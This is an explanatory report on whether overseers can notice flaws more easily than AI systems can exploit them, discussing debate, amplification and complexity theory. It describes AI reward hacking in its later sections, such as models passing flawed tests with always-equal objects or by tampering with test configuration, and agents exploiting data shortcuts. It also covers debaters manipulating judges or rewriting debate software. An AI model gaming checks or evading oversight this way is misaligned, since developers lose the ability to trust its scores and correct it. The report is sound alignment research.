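# Is it easier to notice a vulnerability than to exploit it?

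## What the claim says and why oversight relies on it

Developers train modern AI systems partly by judging their output. An overseer, which can be a person, a second model or both, scores each answer, and training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Overseers have vulnerabilities, or flaws. A vulnerability is a property of a program, model or human judge that lets some input make it behave badly. A tired reader who trusts a confident tone has one, and so does a script that counts keywords. To exploit a flaw is to produce an input, called an exploit, that uses the flaw to get a chosen result. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns a high score this way without doing what its developers wanted.

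As AI systems become more capable than the people and models that oversee them, they become more able to find flaws their overseers never thought of. Several proposals for overseeing such systems depend on the claim that noticing a flaw is easier than exploiting it. "Noticing" here means suspecting, for a stated reason, that a particular flaw exists or is being used, without having a working exploit. If the claim is true, a fairly weak overseer might keep a much stronger system in check. Otherwise, training the system harder against the overseer mostly exposes more of the overseer's flaws.

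*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR AI, reviews popular proposals for aligning AI systems. For each, it rates how able and how motivated the main system would be to exploit the "helper" models around it. The essay describes these ratings as subjective, but it rates many proposals as high risk and none as zero risk. It treats flaws in the helper as the main worry because they can affect what the main system becomes. A main system that is aligned but exploitable is less worrying, since it might eventually repair itself.

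### From a suspicion to a working attack

Turning a first suspicion into a reliable attack takes several kinds of work, and some can take far more effort than others. For example, a C program might copy a user's name into a 64-byte buffer without checking the name's length.

A reviewer who reads the offending line suspects a flaw within seconds, because the pattern is in every textbook on secure programming. To locate the flaw, she works out which inputs reach that line. To confirm that the flaw is real, she enters a 500-character name and watches the program crash. To demonstrate an attack once, she has to go beyond a crash and arrange the surplus bytes so that the program runs a command she chose, though she may do this on her own machine with the protections switched off. Exploiting the flaw reliably on other people's machines is harder still. The operating system shuffles memory addresses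 and blocks code from running in data areas, and the compiler may have placed a check value beside the buffer that reveals the overflow. She may need a second flaw to learn where anything sits in memory. Repairing the flaw takes one line that checks the length, but getting everyone to install the new version is slow.

So for this flaw the suspicion might take seconds and the reliable exploit weeks. (The seconds do assume that the reviewer is looking at the right line. In a program of a million lines, getting her to look there is most of the cost.)

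Suppose an automated grader scores research answers and gives credit for any answer with a citation, without opening the cited source. Exploiting this takes no skill, because an answer can cite an irrelevant or invented source and still get credit. Noticing the flaw takes more work, because a bogus citation looks the same as a good one until someone opens the source. An overseer who read ten thousand graded answers without opening any sources would not find the flaw. Fixing it is also laborious, since the grader would have to fetch each source, read it and decide whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

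One of these flaws is easier to notice than to exploit and the other is harder, so the claim can't hold for all flaws. The grader example also shows that a system can exploit a flaw without anyone suspecting it first. A system in training might add citations to some of its answers by chance, score better on those, and end up adding citations to every answer, without anyone having suspected, located or confirmed the flaw.

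Noticing a flaw can't be harder than exploiting it for a reviewer who turns attacker, because the reviewer has to notice the flaw before using it. This doesn't hold for blind trial and error, which can exploit a flaw that nobody has noticed. Even for a deliberate attacker, the argument only compares the difficulty of suspecting a flaw with the difficulty of exploiting it for that same attacker. The overseer is someone else, who may know less and may be looking at something different.

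### The claim as an inequality

For a flaw v and a resource r, let N(v, r) be the least amount of r with which the overseer can notice v, and let E(v, r) be the least amount with which an attacker can exploit it. The claim for that flaw and that resource is then

N(v, r) < E(v, r).

How hard it is to notice a vulnerability and how hard it is to exploit one both depend on who is doing the work and with what tools. A comparison is therefore informative only when both sides have the same time, tools, information and number of attempts (a matched budget), or when any mismatch is at least stated.

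The resource can be thinking time, if the overseer needs fewer hours or less computation to become suspicious than the attacker needs to build the exploit. It can be knowledge and reasoning ability, if an overseer who understands less than the attacker can still tell that something is wrong. It can be the width of the channel between them, if a message too short to carry a working exploit is still long enough for the overseer to do its job. A fourth sense uses the word "resource" slightly more loosely. The overseer rejects whatever looks suspicious without working out what the attack would have been, and so also rejects some harmless outputs. Every sense needs some limit on these false alarms, because an overseer that flags everything would catch every flaw but be useless.

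These senses come from separate discussions, and someone can accept one while rejecting the others. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) base their method on a closely related claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They add that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. They compare two AI systems of roughly equal strength, one lying and the other refuting. They also rely on short messages, which is the channel sense. They do not claim that a slower or less knowledgeable human would catch the lie alone, and they propose the method partly because an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a human to detect.

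### One cheap flaw is enough

An overseer has many flaws, and the attacker can choose among them, which creates a large asymmetry in the attacker's favor. Suppose that, for one fixed resource, exploiting flaw v takes E(v) and noticing it takes N(v). The attacker has A of that resource, and the overseer has O for each thing it checks. The attacker wins if even one flaw has E(v) ≤ A and N(v) > O, so the overseer is safe only if N(v) ≤ O for every flaw with E(v) ≤ A.

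An average can be badly misleading here. Suppose an overseer has 1,000 flaws. For 999 of them, noticing takes one hour and exploiting takes 100. For the last one, noticing takes 40 hours and exploiting takes a minute. On average, noticing takes about 1.04 hours and exploiting about 99.9, an advantage of roughly 96 to 1 for the overseer. But if the overseer has only eight hours per output, it will miss the last flaw, and the attacker can exploit that flaw every time in a minute. The attacker wouldn't need luck to find it, because a training process that rewards whatever scores well will tend to concentrate on the easiest route to a high score.

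If the two budgets are equal, it is enough for the inequality to hold separately for each flaw the attacker has the budget to exploit, because the overseer then has the budget to notice it. If the attacker has k times the overseer's budget, the overseer needs a margin, N(v) ≤ E(v)/k, for each of those flaws. k can easily become large during training, because a system may produce millions of outputs while a human overseer reads a small sample of them.

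Noticing a vulnerability can mean suspecting either that a flaw exists or that it is being used, which makes the overseer's task somewhat easier. An overseer who wants to find every flaw in advance has to look for all of them, used or not, while one who watches for use only has to notice the flaw exploited in the output at hand. However, training will have favoured flaws that the overseer missed before, and the overseer must notice this one before the damage is done. Debate is an attempt to give the overseer this easier task.

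### Where debate needs the claim

In debate, two AI systems argue against each other before a judge, the overseer in this setting. Both answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge decides who said the most useful true things. The debate is zero-sum. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice and Bob debate where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob, until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge would not have thought of the passport or the expedited service, but can assess each once a debater brings it up.

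Debate thus shifts the work of noticing a flaw from the judge to the opposing debater, who can win by finding it and has about the same ability as the liar, since both debaters can run on the same weights. The judge has the smaller job of confirming the flaw that Bob reports. How much smaller that job is forms part of a wider dispute over whether checking an answer is easier than producing one. The method also requires the debaters to be equally strong. Irving and colleagues write that if Alice is too strong, she may be able to lie in ways Bob cannot refute.

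The researchers' one machine experiment, which used pictures of handwritten digits, illustrates the trouble with "some" and "every". The judge was a small neural network that saw only a few pixels. When shown six random pixels from the digit itself, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debate version, one player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one that it had to declare at the start. They took turns revealing pixels, which neither could fake. The researchers played out all nine possible lies for every image and counted a win for the liar if any of them worked, so the honest player had to beat every lie. The honest player won on 88.9% of images, but on only 74.4% when the liar could change its claim during the game.

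The lies that succeeded clustered on the digits 8 and 9, and it was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. The judge had particular flaws that strong players exploited. Irving and colleagues suspect the cause was a rule that let players reveal only pixels belonging to the stroke. Without that rule, an honest player could have proved that a digit was not an 8 by revealing a dark pixel where an 8 would have a bright one. If they are right, the honest player's problem was mainly that the rules left it no way to show the judge the lie, rather than that it failed to notice the lie.

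A debater might be able to manipulate a judge with sentences, though not with pixels. Section 5.8 of the paper considers whether a strong misaligned system could talk a human judge into something dangerous through text alone, which the paper calls a mind hack. The paper considers it unlikely that one short sentence would be enough, so it proposes keeping statements short enough that an attack needs many of them. Bob then gets a turn before Alice can finish the attack, and he wins the debate by pointing out what she is trying to do.

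This is close to the pure form of this report's claim. Bob must recognise a manipulation from its opening moves with less effort than Alice needs to complete it, even if he couldn't carry it out himself. The judge must still be in a fit state to believe him. The judge must also tell true accusations from false ones, because if Bob can win by alleging manipulation, he has a reason to allege it even when Alice is honest.

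Irving and colleagues are uneasy about this part themselves. They suggest that the first successful hacks might be safely visible, for instance if a debater that is learning to hack the judge suddenly wins every game in which it speaks first. But that doesn't help if the first success already sets a misaligned system free. They also distinguish two grounds for safety. The debaters may stay honest throughout training, or the debate may work well enough to correct a sudden large defection. If only the first holds, safety is probably unstable, because nothing would correct a lapse. They make the same point about flaws in the software that runs the debate. Alice might break into it and change the rules so that both debaters win forever. Bob could again win by exposing the plan, but may not want to, since the plan would also let Bob win forever.

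Debate is still a proposal under test. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists adversarial debate among the oversight methods that the institute wants researchers to try.

### Where amplification needs it

Amplification builds a stronger overseer from many copies of a weaker one. A human who cannot answer a hard question splits it into subquestions, copies of the AI system answer those, and the human combines the results. The system then trains on the combined answer, so its copies do better in the next round. Irving and colleagues describe three parts: an answerer, a questioner that produces the subquestions, and a checker that assembles the final answer. In the plain version, all three learn by imitating examples.

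In plain amplification, a false answer comes to light only if somebody asks a subquestion whose answer conflicts with it. Irving and colleagues compare the assumptions behind debate and plain amplification in section 7 of their paper. Debate assumes that lying is harder than arguing against a lie, given a human judge. Plain amplification assumes that lying is harder than finding the question that exposes the lie, when people do both the questioning and the judging. The second assumption requires more of people. In debate, Bob is trained to find the weak point in Alice's answer and may become better at it than any human. The questioner in plain amplification imitates human questions, so a lie that no human would think to probe goes undetected. Irving and colleagues propose training the questioner as an opponent of the answerer, which makes amplification much like debate.

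Splitting work among copies of an agent also gives an attacker more targets, because an input that corrupts one copy may corrupt others through the answers that copy passes on. Security amplification aims to reverse this by combining copies into a system that is harder to attack than any single copy.

Both methods can also face an attacker that has no plan. Where the helper is an overseer that gives feedback, as in most proposals of this kind, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* treats exploiting the overseer as part of the training objective, and adds that the adversary may in practice be "a relatively stupid optimization process like SGD". SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a model's parameters in small steps to improve its score. The remedy in section 5.8 assumes that Alice is attempting something, but training could slowly push both debaters towards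 a phrase that judges trust more than they should. Bob would then have no attempt to expose, and would find nothing incriminating even if he could read all of Alice's reasoning. He would have to notice that the phrase persuades the judge more than its content warrants, and with shared weights he is probably using it too.

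## Checking a reported flaw compared with finding one

The judge in a debate only has to confirm the flaw that Bob reports. People who think this is easy usually rely on the general rule that verifying a solution is easier than generating one. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of Sudoku, where solving a puzzle takes a lot of trial and error but checking a completed grid is trivial.

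Applied to flaws, the argument is roughly that an exploit is a solution an overseer can test by running it. If someone claims that a 500-character name crashes the program, the overseer can enter one and see whether it does. A correct report can therefore convince an overseer quickly, even one who would never have found the flaw alone. AI assistants about as capable as the attacker can also look for flaws and write the reports, so an overseer with such assistants should be able to notice flaws with less effort than an attacker needs to exploit them.

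The last step has a gap. The general rule is about how hard it is to check an exploit compared with building one, but the claim about oversight is about how hard it is to *suspect* a flaw compared with building an exploit. Someone has to suspect a flaw before there is anything to check.

Running the exploit is also a better test for flaws in software than for flaws in people. If the exploit crashes a program, anyone can recognise the crash. But if the flaw is a human judge's habit of believing any answer with a citation, running the exploit only results in the judge accepting the answer, which would also happen if the answer were correct.

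### Wentworth's objection and Christiano's reply

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth disputes the general rule that verifying a solution is easier than generating one in a post titled *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He thinks people get the rule from the complexity class NP, which is roughly the set of problems whose solutions are easy to verify. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are hard to solve, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP. But the conjecture only covers problems whose solutions are easy to verify, so it doesn't show that verification is easier than generation in general.

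His counterexample concerns programs that halt, or eventually stop running. Generating one is trivial, since a program can just print "hello" and stop, but verifying that an arbitrary program halts is impossible in general. Alan Turing reached this result in 1936, and Scientific American's *Why is Turing's halting problem unsolvable?* presents a proof. The usual proof supposes that some procedure H always gives the right answer. Someone could then write a program D that reads another program's text, uses H to predict whether that program halts when given its own text as input, and does the opposite. When D is given its own text, it runs forever if H predicts that it halts, and halts if H predicts that it runs forever. H is wrong either way, so no such procedure exists.

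This comparison is somewhat uneven because it is between writing one program of the author's choice and checking every possible program. A commenter on Wentworth's post notes that the easiest halting programs to write are also easy to check, since a program without loops or recursive calls always halts.

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the debate paper, replied with an analogy about a pile of sand. If asked for a pile more than six inches tall, he could make one of twelve inches. If someone handed him a pile of 6.0000001 inches, he would need precise instruments and a definition of "tall" to judge it. He could still easily check that someone had made a tall pile, because he could ask them to make it taller. He would treat programs the same way. If he asked for a program that halts and received one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic, he would reject it. Many websites similarly accept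 a limited format such as Markdown instead of raw HTML, because it is hard to verify that a given piece of HTML is harmless.

Wentworth answered that this works less well against an adversary. Someone who wants to deceive the overseer will search for a program that fools both the verification procedure and the person using it. That program won't look borderline, so the person will see no reason to send it back. He thinks verification becomes hard when it has to work for every input an adversary might choose.

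The two also disagreed about what everyday experience shows. Christiano had pointed out that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit. Wentworth replied that nobody expects reviewers or investigators to catch everything, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review papers if missing an error carried a death sentence. Christiano answered that nobody would be competent to write papers under that rule either, and that delegating work to AI only requires a meaningful probability of catching fraud.

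Whether a meaningful probability of detection is enough depends on how many times the attacker needs to succeed. Suppose investigators catch each fraud with probability 20%. Someone who has to commit ten frauds has about an 11% chance of never being caught, so even this weak check is a strong deterrent. If one fraud is enough, the chance of success is 80%. Christiano's standard seems right for ordinary delegated work but much too low for a system that could do irreversible harm with a single output.

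### The position of the interior

Christiano agrees that verifying arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software. He attributes almost all of the difficulty to the "position of the interior", meaning that an attacker can focus on hiding one attack in one place, while a defender has to spread the same effort over everything the attacker might have touched. The blog post *Concentration of resources* (2004) quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier applying the phrase to counterterrorism, where a country has to defend against attacks through its ports, mail and airlines, but a terrorist needs only one weak spot. Schneier makes the same point about computer systems in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's and concludes that the odds favour the attacker.

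For example, suppose an attacker hides a flaw in one of a program's 20,000 functions, and a reviewer has time to read 200 of them carefully. If she can't predict which function the attacker chose, she has a 1% chance of reading it, and even then she might not notice the flaw. If a report names the function, she only has to read that one.

Christiano relies on this difference in his reply to Wentworth. He writes that it is extremely hard to tell whether code has a security problem, but in practice quite easy to verify a correct claim that it has one. He considers this the relevant comparison because overseers will have AI systems making such claims. He challenges Wentworth to produce software with a vulnerability that is really hard to verify even after someone has claimed it exists.

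Schneier (1999) reports in *Security in the Real World* that cryptographers had submitted fifteen designs for a new American encryption standard, and that other cryptographers had already broken four. They broke one of the four during the question session after its presentation, though its designers had presumably studied it for months without seeing the problem.

In the same talk, Schneier explains why this does little to establish that the surviving designs are secure. Anyone can invent an algorithm that they cannot break themselves, he says, and amateurs then wrongly conclude that it is secure. Even the five favourites would need a couple of years of scrutiny before anyone trusted them. He adds that no checklist can show that a product is secure. A homeowner might check every door and window, but a gang of art thieves in California got into houses by cutting through the walls with a chainsaw.

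### Checking, finding and ruling out

Complexity theory offers a way to separate checking a reported flaw from finding one. Let C be a program and w an input of limited length. Let R(C, w) = 1 if C does something forbidden within a fixed time when run on w, and 0 otherwise. An input with R(C, w) = 1 is a *witness* that C has a flaw.

| Task | In symbols | How hard it is | When an overseer needs it |
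|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a proposed exploit | Is R(C, w) = 1 for this w? | In P: one run settles it | When a report comes in |
| Finding an exploit | Find a w with R(C, w) = 1 | An NP search: no known method is fast on every program | While looking for flaws nobody has reported |
| Showing that none exists | R(C, w) = 0 for every w | In coNP: probably no short proof in some cases | Before relying on C to be free of such flaws |

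P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. For a problem in NP, every "yes" answer has a witness that a computer can check in polynomial time, and for a problem in coNP, every "no" answer has one. "C has an exploit" is an NP statement because an exploit proves it. "C has no exploit" is a coNP statement because an exploit refutes it, but if the statement is true, there may be no short proof of it.

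Checking a reported exploit can be vastly faster than searching for one. If a program takes 100-bit inputs and each run takes a microsecond, one run is enough to check an exploit, but trying all 2<sup>100</sup> inputs (about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>) would take roughly 4 × 10<sup>16</sup> years. Many real programs can be searched by better methods than blind search, and complexity classes describe only the worst case, but an adversary has strong reason to aim for that case.

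The halting example blurs the difference between checking with a witness and checking without one. Another commenter on the post gives a clearer example, numbers that are the product of exactly two primes. Generating a large one only requires picking two primes and multiplying them. Verifying one from the product alone seems to require factoring it, which is very hard. But verification is easy if the two primes are supplied with the number, and whoever generated it already has them.

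An overseer could ask a system to attach a proof that its output is harmless, which would shift much of the work to whoever writes the proof. In *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato formalise a similar difference for computer programs, between finding sound statements about a program and checking statements that someone supplies. But a proof's conclusion is guaranteed only if its assumptions hold. Schneier says that when he meets a system with a valid security proof, he attacks the assumptions rather than the logic.

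Many of the questions an overseer has about an AI system's output have the coNP form. One commenter's example is whether a plan contains a hidden message that would end the world. If there is no such message, that isn't easy to verify by reading the plan. The same commenter thinks that recognising the first half of a strategy for taking over the world may be even harder, perhaps closer to PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in games of limited length.

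Another commenter asks what happens if an AI system reports a problem, developers fix it, and the system looks again. Each round only requires developers to check a reported flaw, which is easier than finding one, but the process never shows that no problems remain. When the reports stop, the program may be free of flaws, or the system may have reached the limit of its ability or found a flaw and not reported it.

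### How the debate proofs handle "for every"

Debate deals with the missing proof by giving Bob the job of refuting the claim. In the shortest debate that Irving and colleagues analyse, Alice wins on question q if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1.

Here x is Alice's statement, y is Bob's reply, and H is the judge, modelled as a polynomial-time algorithm. Alice needs a statement that survives every possible reply. The judge only has to check one reply, because Bob offers his best, and if that fails, the others would too. If Alice claims that a program has no exploit, Bob only has to produce one to refute her.

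Longer debates can make a large claim checkable by narrowing it down. In an example from the same paper, Alice states how many primes lie below some large number and how many of those lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of the half counts is also false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they repeat this until a single number is left, which the judge tests for primality. A range of about a million numbers takes about twenty halvings. With a polynomial number of turns, debates of this kind can settle any question in PSPACE.

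However, the theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally. The proof therefore assumes that Bob finds the false half whenever there is one. Irving and colleagues describe the complexity results only as analogies, and don't expect practical machine learning to solve all of PSPACE.

Later theory reduces the judge's work further. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that if debate can decide a yes-or-no question about an n-bit input, the judge only needs to read on the order of log n bits of the transcript. For a million-bit input, that is about 20 bits times a constant. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) also limits the honest debater's work. One version covers problems where a system proposes a solution and then argues for it. The judge checks a constant number of steps in the argument, and the honest debater runs in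 polynomial time, excluding the time needed to find the solution.

### Underhanded C and jury trials

Wentworth and Christiano also argued about real cases. Wentworth suggested looking for hard-to-verify flaws in the obfuscated C contest, where entrants write programs in the language C that are deliberately difficult to read. Christiano answered that he had looked at some results from the Underhanded C contest, where entrants write programs that look innocent but secretly do something malicious. He said laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out, and he hadn't seen one that took significant expertise or time to recognise as plausible.

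This is decent evidence that checking a report takes little effort, at least for small programs written by people. It is hardly evidence about finding the flaw, because someone has already told the reader where to look. Programmers disagree about how a reviewer would do without that help. Some expect ordinary testing and compiler warnings to catch most entries, while others have read winning entries without working out what the code was doing.

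There is a further limit to the example. Contestants try to get past a reader, and they have no particular reason to make the trick hard to explain afterwards. An AI system in training against an overseer with good assistants would have such a reason, because an attack that still looks harmless after an accurate report would score better. Christiano's own test allows for this. He asks whether there are flaws that take an hour to verify, or ten hours, or a hundred, and how much expertise they demand. In software there is also a fallback. If Alice claims a vulnerability and he can't follow her reasoning, she can prove it by attacking the system. (Wentworth doubts that the lack of known counterexamples says much, since people might not recognise one.)

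Wentworth's other example was jury trials, which he calls notoriously unreliable. He infers that a lawyer can sometimes point out a real problem in the other side's evidence or logic that an ordinary juror still can't verify. If so, a correct report of a flaw isn't always easy to check.

A commenter objected that juries could be unreliable for other reasons. The court may explain the criteria badly, or jurors may understand the criteria and ignore them. Wentworth's inference holds only if juries are unreliable because jurors sincerely apply the right criteria and still fail, which the commenter guessed is the least important cause. It also depends on juries misjudging the arguments the lawyers actually made. If neither lawyer raised the decisive point, a wrong verdict isn't evidence of how hard that point was to check.

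The objection seems right, and general complaints about juries aren't enough to answer it. To support Wentworth, researchers would need trials in which they independently know the correct verdict, a lawyer clearly identified the decisive error, and the jury still got it wrong. But some overseers are more like juries than like C programmers. Nobody can test a verdict by running it, and the same is true of much of the advice an AI system might give. For outputs like these, the argument's premise that the overseer can test an exploit by running it is false.

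### "Easier" and "easy"

Wentworth returned to the dispute in 2024 with *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. His best guess was that most of their disagreements about AI come from Christiano's belief that verification is generally "easy", which Wentworth thinks it usually isn't. He expects that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, he would usually find it bad in some way he hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. One example is a desk and screen that hold his neck at an awkward angle. He feels sore hours later and has to investigate to work out why. He expects people who delegate alignment research to AI systems to end up with work whose flaws are similarly hard to notice.

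A commenter who sides with Christiano replied that this was different from the original claim, which was that verification is *easier than generation*. Hidden defects in a refrigerator count against that claim only if building a better refrigerator from scratch would be easier than noticing them. Another commenter made the same point with a pepper grinder. He can easily see that it works but has no idea how to make one.

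The distinction between checking a reported flaw and finding one is a good one, but it helps Christiano's side less than it might seem. The relative effort of the two matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to delegate work or do it alone. But an overseer facing an adversary still needs enough resources to do the checking, even if checking is much easier than finding.

Wentworth also wrote that his argument holds even if most properties are easy to verify, as long as there is one that people can't check and their survival depends on. His candidates include strategic deception, whether a system builds another AI, and whether its notion of "human" or "dead" carries over to new situations the way people's notions do. A commenter replied that strategic deception covers many different features, some of which developers can verify. Catching the simple forms gives developers evidence about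 what their training produces, and they can change the training or stop until they understand it better. This seems a sensible use of partial verification, but it doesn't address a form of deception that no one can check and that needs to succeed only once.

Several commenters thought complexity theory had misled both sides, because a lack of computing power isn't what makes many real tasks hard. Wentworth says he couldn't write down a formal test for whether a refrigerator is the best one for him by his own long-term values. He also couldn't check a purported proof that it is, because he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell good assumptions from bad ones. In the notation above, nobody has defined R. If an assistant reports that the refrigerator is noisy, he can still check by listening to it, but there is no agreed way to confirm a claim that the refrigerator conflicts with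 his deeper values.

(Commenters also disputed the portrait of Christiano. One of them pointed out that he considers it hard to verify whether a job candidate is any good, which is an odd view for someone who thinks verification is generally easy.)

### The cost of getting a report

The verification argument leaves out the effort of finding the flaw. Let F(v) be the least effort an assistant needs to find and describe flaw v, and let K(v) be the effort the overseer needs to confirm the description. Together they spend F(v) + K(v), against the attacker's E(v). The argument gives good reason to expect K(v) to be small, at least where someone can demonstrate the flaw, but it doesn't limit how large F(v) can be.

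If the assistant can find a flaw only by building a working exploit, F(v) is about as large as E(v), and the assistant and overseer together do slightly more work than an equally skilled attacker. They do less work than the attacker only if the assistant can recognise the flaw without building the exploit, as the reviewer did with the unchecked 64-byte buffer. Even when the assistant has to build the exploit, the overseer may still benefit, because its own share of the work is only K(v) and it can be less skilled than the attacker.

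The argument therefore implies that a flaw is easy to confirm once someone reports it, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will. Training the assistants only partly helps. Developers can reward an assistant for each flaw they confirm, but when it reports nothing, they usually can't tell whether there was no attack or the assistant missed one. The damage that would settle the question may take months to appear.

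## Cases where exploiting is easier than noticing

An overseer can lose to a blind search that exploits a flaw nobody has noticed, or to someone who planted a flaw and holds a secret that the overseer lacks. An attacker with a plan has to notice a flaw before exploiting it, which suggests that an equally capable assistant could notice it too, unless the attacker holds such a secret.

### Search without a plan

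Reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on the scores of its own answers, can act as a search of this kind. Suppose one answer in 10,000 happens to exploit a flaw in the grader, and each round of training raises the odds of such answers by 10% because they score a little better than the rest. They make up about 1.2% of answers after 50 rounds and 58% after 100, and the model never needs to represent the flaw.

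The slow start gives an overseer some chance of noticing. If she reads 20 answers per round, two or three of her first 1,000 will be exploits. She still has to recognise them, which would be hard if they were invented citations, for example.

The attacker can also be much weaker than the system it beats. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* describes an attack on KataGo, a program that plays Go at a superhuman level. Researchers trained an opponent specifically to beat it, with less than 14% of the computation that went into training KataGo, and the opponent won 97% of its games. Letting KataGo search longer before each move made the attack harder, but it still worked at 10 million search steps. (KataGo was a fixed target that couldn't learn from its losses, as an overseer might.)

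The researchers Wei Dai and Evan Hubinger argued about how much of a threat such a search poses to amplification. Hubinger expected the most worrying attacks on the overseer to come from the model, because he expected it to be much cleverer than the training process. He allowed for one mixed case, in which a model manipulates its own training updates so that its attack looks like an accident of training.

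Dai replied that a simple process with far more computing power can search harder than a clever model. The simple process would take longer to develop each attack, but with enough compute it would eventually find all of them. He also doubted that training would stay simple. Amplification is supposed to remain competitive by adopting new advances in machine learning, some of which may make training smarter. In the early rounds, the model and the overseer are also both weak, so even a moderately clever training process could outdo them.

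Hubinger conceded the point about compute but argued that training changes a model slowly and continuously, so there should always be an earlier model whose amplified version can oversee the current one and catch an attack while it is still developing. He proposed inspecting successive models to do this. Dai wasn't convinced that training will always be slow and continuous. Dai argued that humans sometimes jump straight to a solution, so algorithms that do this must exist, and someone could add pattern recognisers to gradient descent that predict where it is heading and skip ahead.

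Dai seems right that the search will find the flaw, and Hubinger has a good reply about how much time the overseer will have. But time only helps if something looks wrong along the way. Hubinger acknowledged that his scheme fails if some strategy convinces the overseer that the model is acceptable and training can easily reach that strategy without passing through anything that looks unacceptable. He gave reasons to hope such strategies are rare, but when Dai asked what looking for attacks would consist of, Hubinger called it a very open question.

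Hubinger and Dai disagreed partly because they had different training methods in mind. In Hubinger's version, the model learns its answers by imitating the amplified overseer, and a separate signal rewards it for being transparent. Dai was thinking of reinforcement learning for the answers too, which rewards the model for exploiting any flaw in how the overseer scores them. Dai said he would be a lot more optimistic about Hubinger's version, and Hubinger mostly agreed that Dai's was harder.

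In a separate exchange with Dai, Christiano suggested limiting the search by keeping the trained model close to one that only imitates. He thought this would be tricky but might help. His larger concern was that a competitive system must be able to search many actions for the one with the highest estimated value, so developers need to fix the flaws in the estimate anyway.

### Whether models recognise the exploits they use

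Researchers can test for exploitation without measuring what a model knows. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) counts a response as a hack if it earns the reward only while the loophole exists. In one experiment, a three-billion-parameter model learned to copy an answer hinted at in the prompt of a maths problem, and failed once the researchers removed or replaced the hint. By this test, a system can exploit a flaw it has no concept of, and researchers would need a separate measurement to find out whether it has one.

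Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, made both measurements throughout training. They trained models on programming problems with an incomplete set of tests that had three known loopholes. One let a program return an object that compares as equal to anything, so it always matched the right answer. The others let a program end the test run early or tamper with the test configuration. A complete set of tests, which did not affect the reward, showed whether each program actually worked.

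The main 14-billion-parameter model's pass rate on the flawed tests climbed to 86%. Its pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% around training step 100, then fell to 12%. By the end, about 65% of the model's programs were hacks, meaning they passed the flawed tests and almost entirely failed the complete ones.

The researchers tested what the model recognised by showing it a fixed set of solutions at many points in training. They asked whether each one solved the task, whether the grader would accept it, and what would explain the difference. Two other models scored the replies. The model's ability to judge correctness passed the researchers' threshold at about step 27, its ability to predict the grader's verdict at about step 47, and its ability to explain an exploit at about step 103. Sustained hacking, defined as a hack rate of at least 25% at two checkpoints in a row, began only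 at about step 164.

Evidence on whether models exploit flaws blindly is more mixed early in training. In one example from step 40, the model already used an object that equals anything, and treated this as a proper solution in its reasoning. By step 140, it acknowledged that the trick didn't solve the problem but would pass the tests. On a fixed set of hacks, the share of replies defending the hack as correct fell from 82% at step 40 to 14% at step 200, while the share admitting that it was wrong rose from 11% to 74%. Plausibly, the model first found the exploit by trial and error, then came to understand it before using it often.

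An overseer could use that understanding as a warning. Some checkpoints hacked less than 5% of the time, but their replies showed a good grasp of the exploits, and 20 steps later their hack rate was 37%. The model's ordinary reasoning left out about a third of the exploit recognition that direct questions brought out. However, the researchers could ask such good questions because they had the complete tests and knew which solutions were hacks. An overseer who doesn't know a flaw exists couldn't assemble that set of solutions.

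Repairing the grader didn't remove the model's understanding of the exploits either. When Beigi and colleagues closed two of the three loopholes midway, the model switched to the third. When they instead rewarded the model for passing the complete tests, the hack rate fell from 40% to 3%, but the model could still explain the exploits about as well as before. After 80 steps with the repaired grader, they restored the flawed one, and sustained hacking returned within 22 steps.

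Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, looked at finished systems rather than a model in training. They gave seven AI agents, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, small prediction tasks with a shortcut hidden in the data. In one task each row of data came from some entity, such as a user or device, and the quantity to predict was

y = βᵀx + b<sub>e</sub> + noise.

An agent can learn the part of the target that depends on the features x. The offset b<sub>e</sub> is a random number for entity e, so it can't be predicted from the features. But the same entities appeared in the training data and the public test, so an agent could score very well on that test by looking up each entity's average in the training data. A hidden test used new entities, for which the lookup was useless.

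On average, two AI judges classified 57.1% of runs across three such tasks as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% on the entity task and 16.3% on a task with nothing to learn, where the only honest result was chance accuracy. Prohibiting such shortcuts in the instructions lowered the overall rate by only about six percentage points.

The researchers then had another AI judge look for signs of awareness in the runs that both judges had called hacking. Six of the seven agents showed awareness in at least 88% of those runs, but Kimi K2.5 showed none in 47% of its 34 hacking runs. "Awareness" here includes both promoting the shortcut and doubting it. DeepSeek V4 Pro presented the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9% of its hacking runs and explicitly questioned whether it was valid in 1.1%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 43.2% and 34.7%. An agent that reports success after finding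 that entity averages predict the answer has identified the pattern it is using, but it hasn't necessarily noticed the flaw, which would mean suspecting that something is wrong with the test.

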